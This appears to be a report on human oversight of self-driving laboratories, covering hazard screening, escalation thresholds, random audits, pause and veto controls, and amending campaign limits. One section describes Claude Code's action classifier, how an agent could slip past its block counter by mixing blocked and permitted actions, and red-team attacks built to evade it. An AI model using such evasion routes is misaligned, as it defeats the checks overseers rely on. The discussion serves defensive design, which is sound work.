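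El Agente Seguro is a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues described in a June 2026 preprint. Liu and colleagues name it as a candidate for the hazard assessment they propose adding in Toronto, but they have not tested that combination. They also have not tested a campaign in which a dangerous condition triggers human review and the reviewer decides whether the work resumes or ends. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), which *Nature Reviews Chemistry* published in 2025, compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous systems. It is a perspective on where safety research should go and does not test a screening system.

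Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, now in research preview, puts safety limits into the driver, the software that connects an agent to a device. Users describe the device in ordinary language, and the driver produces a file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which limits the driver enforces. The limits can cover a robot arm's speed and angles, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*. But a recipe can spoil an experiment while every device stays within its limits. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize the errors as physical failures, not software bugs. Anthropic plans further safety evaluations with its partners and has not published false-alarm or miss rates for the limits.

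The best measurements come from a system that monitors people instead of screening proposed experiments. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested cameras and AI models for a self-driving laboratory in Liverpool, using them to detect people without lab coats and people on the floor who might have had an accident. The following error rates come from recorded images with up to three people in view.

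| Model | Looking for | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Person on the floor | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Person on the floor | 2.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8-pose | Person on the floor | 36.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaVA-7B | Missing lab coat | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | Missing lab coat | 23.3% | 11.0% |

The choice between these models depends on how much harm false alarms and missed accidents would each do. If one image in 10,000 showed a real accident and the error rates stayed the same, LLaVA-Phi3 would raise about 1,700 false alarms per 10,000 images, and people would soon ignore its alarms. YOLOv8-pose would raise about 230, but would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the accident. The test used staged accidents, so the miss rates for real ones could be higher or lower.

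LLaVA-Phi3 also gave an unusable answer for 19.5% of the images when used to detect people on the floor. A laboratory needs a default for such cases, which should be to ask a person if the experiment is expensive or hazardous. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models plan laboratory work, found significant deficiencies in their understanding of complex risks, partly because they have trouble recognising transparent glassware. A model's approval is a weak reason to let a hazardous experiment run without review.

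### Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks

Repeated refusals can also trigger review by a person. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval, according to Anthropic. A laboratory could likewise stop running recipes automatically once its software has rejected several in a row.

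Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is attempting something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misinterpreted the task, and a person should investigate in either case. Counting total blocks also catches an agent that never has three in a row because it mixes blocked actions with permitted ones.

A laboratory would have to choose its own numbers. If its screen wrongly rejects 10% of sound recipes, and these errors are independent, the chance of three wrong rejections in a row during a campaign of 60 is about 5%. At an error rate of 0.4%, the chance is less than one in 200,000. A limit of 20 total rejections would be far too high for a campaign of 60, because the screen could reject a third of all the proposals before anyone was asked.

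The fallback counts only the actions that the classifier blocks, so an agent whose harmful actions all get through will never trigger it. It also returns control to people who may review poorly. They may pay more attention after a series of blocks, but Anthropic has not reported testing this.

### Missed faults, drifting thresholds and combined risks

The most serious objection to escalation is that a person never sees the faults the software misses. In the earlier set of 400 proposals, two were faulty. If the software flags 70% of faulty proposals and 5% of sound ones, it sends about 21 proposals to the chemist and misses an average of 0.6 faulty ones, which even a perfect reviewer could not catch.

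Escalation stops more faults than careless review of every proposal, but fewer than careful review would, if a laboratory could manage it. Reading the 21 flagged proposals at five minutes each takes under two hours, compared with 33 hours for all 400. About one in 15 of the flagged proposals is faulty, compared with one in 200 overall, so the reviewer has more reason to stay alert. A reviewer who catches half the flagged faults stops 0.7 faults on average. A reviewer who read all 400 would stop 0.27 at the coding testers' detection rate, or 1.4 at the radiologists' rate.

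Thresholds can also drift. People who are tired of false alarms may raise the thresholds a little at a time until hardly any experiments reach a reviewer. A distance trigger can weaken even if nobody changes it, because each completed experiment becomes a new reference point. A series of 2 °C steps like the earlier one would then never trigger a review. Measuring distance from the experiments a person originally approved would prevent this.

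Improving a screen can create new gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks to get past Claude Code's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On a fresh set of attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. A laboratory that changes a threshold should test the new setting on faults the old one caught, and record the change as an amendment to the campaign limits.

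Experiments that look safe individually can also be dangerous together. One recipe may leave nitric acid in a shared waste bottle, and the next may add ethanol. The two can react and burst the bottle, although neither recipe would trigger a review on its own. *Safe-SDL* raises the same concern about networks of laboratories that exchange materials. The best solution is to apply the triggers to shared containers, running totals and whole batches as well as to single recipes. Software can check all 1,770 pairs in a batch of 60 recipes in moments, but it can find only the incompatibilities on its list. Running totals also prevent an agent from avoiding a $500 threshold by splitting a $900 experiment into two $450 ones.

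Some faults give no warning. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. Mass spectrometry could not tell the two apart, so the system carried on to the next reactions and ended with a complex mixture. No threshold on the mass signal would have flagged the by-product. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance as a second kind of measurement.

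### Random audits of unflagged experiments

A laboratory can look for missed faults by picking unflagged experiments at random and having a specialist examine them closely. If the specialist finds no faults in $m$ experiments, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged experiments that are faulty is

$$1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

This assumes that the specialist catches every fault. A specialist who catches only half would need about twice as many experiments to establish the same limit.

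| Experiments audited, no faults found | Upper limit on faulty share |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

The share of faults among unflagged experiments can be low even if the software misses most faults, because faults may be rare. The miss rate, which is the number of faults missed divided by all faults, is much harder to estimate than that share.

Suppose a laboratory has 4,000 proposals, 20 of them faulty, and the software flags 14 of the 20 along with 5% of the sound ones. It misses the other six faults, a true miss rate of 30%. Those six are among 3,787 unflagged experiments, so a random audit of 300 has about a 61% chance of finding none of them. A clean audit would still be compatible with as many as 36 missed faults, which, with the 14 flagged, would mean a miss rate of 72%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was no higher than 30%,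 the laboratory would have to audit about 1,320 unflagged experiments and find no faults. Because there are six to find, it would very likely find at least one and have to audit even more.

Testing the software with planted faults gives an estimate of its detection rate much faster than random audits do. If it flags 70 of 100 faulty test recipes, the 95% confidence interval is about 60 to 79%, and the test uses no robot time. However, the test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Random audits can reveal other kinds, so even 30 a month are worth doing, as long as nobody treats a month in which they find no faults as proof that the screen works.

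Auditors can get more from the same effort by sampling expensive experiments more often. If they examine one in five of the expensive experiments and one in 50 of the cheap ones, each fault they find represents about five among the expensive experiments and about 50 among the cheap ones. Auditing after the run lets the specialist check the results as well as the recipe. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that laboratories publish error rates for each step, the ways their systems fail, and documented limits for unattended operation. If they also published the number of flags, audits and missed faults, other laboratories could judge whether a screen is good enough to copy.

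## Pausing, editing and vetoing experiments in a running campaign

After a chemist approves a campaign, the software can start experiments without further approval. People can still intervene in each experiment, but they can change less as it progresses. An experiment begins as a proposal and joins the queue once it passes the checks on the campaign limits. It starts when the robot is free and finishes when its result arrives.

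| State | Pause | Edit | Veto | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Delays the decision | Changes the recipe at no cost | Discards the recipe | Can keep it from starting |
| Queued | Holds the queue | Changes the recipe | Removes it from the queue | Can keep it from starting |
| Started | Holds the run, ideally at a safe point | Can change only the remaining steps | Ends the run, but the materials are gone | Halts the equipment and may ruin the sample |
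| Finished | No effect | Can correct only the record | Can keep the result out of the model | No effect |

An edited recipe needs the same checks as a new one, even if a chemist made the edit. Someone who raises the temperature from 75 to 90 °C to save time may not notice that the solvent is acetonitrile, which boils at about 82 °C at atmospheric pressure.

### Stopping the queue and stopping the experiment

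Bluesky is open-source software that runs experiments at synchrotrons, large facilities that produce X-ray beams for research. Its queue server holds a list of plans, each a set of instructions for the instrument. According to Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API*, an operator can add, change, move or remove any plan that has not started. Another command stops the queue after the current plan finishes. To interrupt the current plan, the operator pauses it and then chooses how to continue.

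| Command | What the instrument does | How the history counts the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred pause | Continues to the next checkpoint, then waits | Not yet decided |
| Immediate pause | Stops now and goes back to the last checkpoint if the plan resumes | Not yet decided |
| Stop | Cleans up and ends the plan | Success |
| Abort | Cleans up and ends the plan | Failure |
| Halt | Ends the plan without cleaning up | Failure |

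A checkpoint is a place from which the plan can safely restart. In an example from Bluesky's *state machine*, a scan takes ten measurements with a checkpoint before each. If the operator requests a deferred pause during the fourth measurement, the instrument completes that measurement before pausing. After an immediate pause, it would have to repeat the measurement when the scan resumed.

In the experiment-control software Bluesky, Stop and Abort do the same thing to the equipment, but only Stop records the run as a success. A chemist who presses Stop because a reaction is overheating therefore leaves a record of a successful run. Control System Studio's *Queue Server*, which describes an operator panel for Bluesky, makes the choice harder by calling Stop "graceful" and Abort "immediate", which wrongly implies that they halt the equipment differently.

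A plan that fails or that somebody stops goes back to the front of the queue. The queue does not restart automatically, but when someone restarts it, that plan runs first. A chemist who stops a dangerous experiment must therefore also remove it from the queue. Clearing the queue does not stop the plan that is already running.

Operators can also lock the queue, for example while a scientist changes samples, so that remote users and software agents cannot edit it or start new plans. The lock does not stop a queue that is already running, so the scientist has to stop it separately.

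### Where an experiment can safely stop

Suppose the chemist pauses the robot 20 minutes into a 40-minute heating step and takes half an hour to decide what to do. If the heater stays on, the reaction gets 70 minutes of heat. If it switches off, the reaction slows by an unknown amount as the vial cools. Either way, the yield is no longer a result of the approved recipe. Some reactions also produce their own heat, and an emergency stop that turns off everything, including the cooling, could make them more dangerous.

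Living cultures keep growing while a robot is paused. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes will quadruple during a one-hour pause. If the robot stops for 20 minutes with a plate half filled, the filled wells react for an extra 20 minutes. Anyone who analyses the results without knowing about the pause could wrongly attribute the difference to the chemistry being tested.

Pausing can also affect the equipment. Agilent's *Pausing the run*, part of a manual for plate-handling robots, states that a pause stops the orbital shaker, which the operator must restart by hand before continuing. If the operator forgets, the samples may go unmixed for the rest of the run. A less disruptive option, "Finish, no new plates", completes the plates in progress but admits no new ones.

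Agilent's emergency button is meant for dangerous situations, not for reconsidering a run. On one of its protein-preparation robots, the button stops the moving head immediately, while an ordinary pause lets the current task finish, according to Agilent's *Emergency stops and pauses*. That robot can usually resume afterwards, but Agilent's *Stopping the run* warns that users of its general control software may not be able to.

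Bluesky lets the author of a plan mark it as impossible to resume, for instance because the sample is melting or ageing. Any request to pause then aborts the plan. A scientist who paused only to check a reading would lose the experiment, so the operator's screen should show which plans have this setting.

The person who approves a campaign should therefore ask where each type of experiment can stop. In the running example, the safest points to stop are before the robot mixes the ingredients, and after the vial has cooled and the robot has measured the yield. The chemist may also be able to stop between mixing and heating, but only if the mixture is stable at room temperature.

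### Which controls have a record of live use

The most detailed record comes from AlabOS, the software that runs the A-Lab. An operator can cancel any experiment or task. If the task has not started, AlabOS removes it. If it is running, the program for that task controls how it halts, so that the robots are not interrupted abruptly. The furnace task can hold eight samples, so cancelling it because of one bad recipe would also stop up to seven others.

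When something goes wrong, AlabOS can retry the operation or send an operator a message with a list of possible responses. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2024), in *AlabOS*, report error rates from about a year and a half of operation and some 3,500 samples. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Task | Times run | Runs with an error | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating in a box furnace | 403 | 20 | 17 |
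| Heating under controlled gas | 27 | 6 | 2 |
| Grinding and recovering powder | 2,818 | 118 | 28 |
| X-ray measurement | 2,658 | 126 | 32 |

The laboratory rescued about three-quarters of the powder and X-ray runs that had errors, but only three of the 20 box-furnace runs. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how many recovery routines they had written for each task. Each box-furnace run can hold eight samples, so the 17 runs that were not rescued could have affected up to 136 samples.

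These figures are good evidence that people and software can recover from faults, but they don't show how well vetoes work, because Fei and colleagues do not report how often an operator cancelled an experiment or whether the samples were still usable. The Agilent and Bluesky manuals describe working commands but give no failure rates, and nobody used the Toronto laboratory's emergency stop during its campaign.

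### What happens if nobody answers

A laboratory that asks for a decision on experiments has to choose whether to run them only after somebody approves them or to run them unless somebody vetoes them within a set time.

UniteLabs' *Human in the Loop* documents a function that pauses a run until an operator confirms that it can continue. The run fails if nobody responds within the time limit, which is one hour by default. By contrast, VAILabs, a system for running research pipelines, goes on to the next stage if it detects no input, though users can pause it at any stage and change the settings (*Virtual Laboratories*, 2025).

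Suppose the chemist allows two hours for a veto and leaves at 17:00, just as the software proposes a recipe. The robot starts it at 19:00 and has a result at 20:00. The software then proposes another recipe, and the cycle repeats every three hours. By 09:00 the robot has finished five experiments, and the chemist had no chance to veto any of them.

The software could avoid the idle time by proposing each recipe two hours before its start. The robot would then run all night, but the software would choose each recipe without the results of the two experiments before it.

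| Rule | Experiments finished from 17:00 to 09:00 | Finished with no chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Run only after approval, none approved in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Two-hour window, one proposal at a time | 5 | 5 |
| Two-hour window, proposals two hours ahead | 16 | 14 |
| Campaign approval, no window | 16 | 16 |

With one proposal at a time, the robot stands idle for 11 of the 16 hours, waiting out veto windows when nobody is there to review the proposals. This is the worst of the four arrangements because it loses most of the throughput of campaign approval without adding any review. If proposals arrive evenly through the week and the chemist works five eight-hour days, only about 30% of the two-hour windows even partly overlap with working hours.

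A veto window makes sense only while somebody is watching. During the day, the laboratory could use one for moderately expensive recipes. At night, it could let cheap and safe recipes run without delay and hold the rest for approval. The log should record whether a person approved the experiment or merely failed to object, since the second may mean nobody saw it.

Waiting for approval can ruin samples too. If the request comes after the robot has filled a plate, a one-hour time limit may mean losing the whole plate. The request should come before the robot mixes anything.

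### What vetoes and edits do to the search

The software counts a queued experiment as pending and avoids choosing others like it. If the chemist vetoes recipe B from the earlier example, the software must remove B from the pending set. Otherwise, it will keep avoiding the nearly identical B2 even though B will never produce a result.

Removing B also returns B's own score to 76, the highest of all the candidates, so the software immediately proposes B again. If the chemist blocks only that exact recipe, the software will propose B2 next. The chemist could spend the afternoon rejecting recipes that are each one degree apart.

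A repeated veto should become a constraint based on the reason for the veto. If recipe B is dangerous because it heats acetonitrile above its boiling point, the rule should exclude every recipe that does so. If the laboratory has run out of a reagent, the rule should expire when the delivery arrives. If the chemist merely expects a poor yield, a permanent rule would prevent the software from ever testing that opinion. The software can suggest a constraint after two or three similar vetoes, but the chemist should confirm its scope.

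The software must not record a veto as a bad result. If it entered a yield of 0% for B, the model's prediction for B2 would fall from 65.5% to 2.8%, although nobody had run either recipe.

When a chemist edits a proposed experiment, the model should learn from the conditions the robot actually used, including any pause. Suppose the software proposes a reaction at 75 °C, the chemist changes it to 65 °C, and the yield is 50%. If the software stores that yield under 75 °C, it will lower its predictions for temperatures around 75 °C, which it has not tested. The record should also keep the original proposal for later analysis.

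By default, Bluesky keeps a queued plan's identification number when someone edits the plan, even if the new plan is completely different. Optimisation software that matches results to proposals by number could then attach the result to the wrong recipe. An optional setting assigns a new number, but the optimisation software must then be notified that the old proposal no longer exists.

### How missing vetoes mislead later analysis

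Bluesky's history lists only plans that ran. If a chemist removes a plan from the queue, the history contains no record that the software proposed it, so the laboratory has to log the veto elsewhere.

Suppose the software proposes 100 experiments, ten of them faulty, and a reviewer vetoes eight of the ten. The robot runs the other 92, of which two are faulty. Someone who looks only at the experiments that ran will calculate a fault rate of 2.2% and may conclude that the software no longer needs a reviewer, although the rate without one would be 10%. A laboratory that does not record vetoes could therefore switch to approving whole campaigns because approving experiments one at a time had kept the fault rate low.

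Leaving vetoes out of the log can also mislead later readers about the science. If a chemist keeps removing hot reactions because they smell, a reader may assume that the software found high temperatures unpromising. Even with a complete log, readers cannot tell whether vetoed reactions would have worked. A laboratory could find out by running a random tenth of the safe, cheap recipes that chemists veto on scientific grounds.

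A useful log entry records the original recipe, the decision, who made it, when and why. Existing tools cover only part of this. Bluesky has an experimental feature that records when a run pauses and resumes, but not who intervened or why. UniteLabs' example approval form requires a yes or no answer but lets the reviewer leave the notes blank. A laboratory can make the reason compulsory by removing the default value from the notes field.

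### Campaigns that changed midway

Snapp and Brown have the longest record of changing a campaign while it ran. From their 25,000 experiments, they identified six settings worth adjusting and four kinds of plot to guide the adjustments. For example, they recommend widening a range when the best results lie at its edge and the material allows it.

Another plot compares predictions with measurements. A model trained on 13,250 of Snapp and Brown's results rated some of the best structures too low because it smoothed over a narrow peak. Training on only the 4,060 results nearest the peak improved predictions there, but using only the nearest 410 made them worse. This is evidence that the adjustment can improve a model, but they did not run a second campaign without it to test whether it led to better final structures.

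An agent can also revise a campaign. Möller and colleagues describe an agent that found and corrected a measurement failure partway through its contact-angle campaign. The best angle improved from 71.4° to 67.8°, still outside the target of 65° ± 1°. The agent concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended a different formulation. The correction kept the campaign within its original purpose, but a new formulation could introduce new hazards and should need a person's approval.

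In the team's flow-chemistry campaign, the yield rose from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments, but the operator changed the objective partway through. As with the changes between rounds at Ginkgo, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from that change. A laboratory could test a change of settings by alternating between the old and new versions for 20 experiments, with each version learning only from its own new results. This would provide more evidence than most published campaigns do, although ten experiments per version would reveal only a large difference.

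### Amending the approved limits

Some of these changes stay within the approved limits, and others alter the limits themselves. The Toronto team's new injection limit bypassed the approval step because Liu and colleagues had not built a way to amend a campaign. Four requirements would prevent such a bypass.

Each amendment creates a new numbered version of the limits, and the old version stays readable. Every experiment is labeled with the number of the version under which it started.

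A specific reason for a change, such as "best yields at the 90 °C edge", is much more informative to a later reader than "range updated". It also lets the approver judge whether the change would solve the problem.

Anyone in the laboratory should be able to tighten a campaign's limits immediately, although doing so unnecessarily may slow the search. Loosening a limit carelessly could hurt someone, so only a person with authority to approve the campaign should be able to do it. That person should see the old and new limits together and sign before the software uses the new ones.

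**A rule for experiments already in the queue.** The right rule depends on the amendment:

| Amendment | Approval before it takes effect | Queued experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range | No, but notify the approver | Remove any outside the new range |
| Wider range or new material | Yes, including a hazard check | Keep, but rescore against the new options |
| Larger budget | Yes | Keep |
| New objective | Yes | Withdraw and choose again |
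| New κ or training data | Only if the original approval covered the policy | Rescore |

Suppose the chemist lowers the maximum temperature from 100 to 80 °C while one reaction is heating at 95 °C and six are waiting, two of them set to run above 80 °C. The laboratory should first stop the queue from starting anything new, then save the new version, remove the two recipes that exceed the limit, check the other four and restart the queue. If it changes the limit while the queue is still running, one of those two recipes could start before the software removes it.

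The software may not recheck the queue by itself after an amendment. Bluesky validates plans as they enter the queue, so a laboratory using it should resubmit the waiting plans. Bluesky rejects a whole batch if one plan is invalid, but the error report identifies which plan failed.

The reaction already heating at 95 °C needs a separate decision. If the chemist lowered the temperature limit to save energy, the reaction can finish. If the chemist lowered it because another vial had burst, someone who knows the reaction has to decide whether cooling it now is safer than letting it finish.
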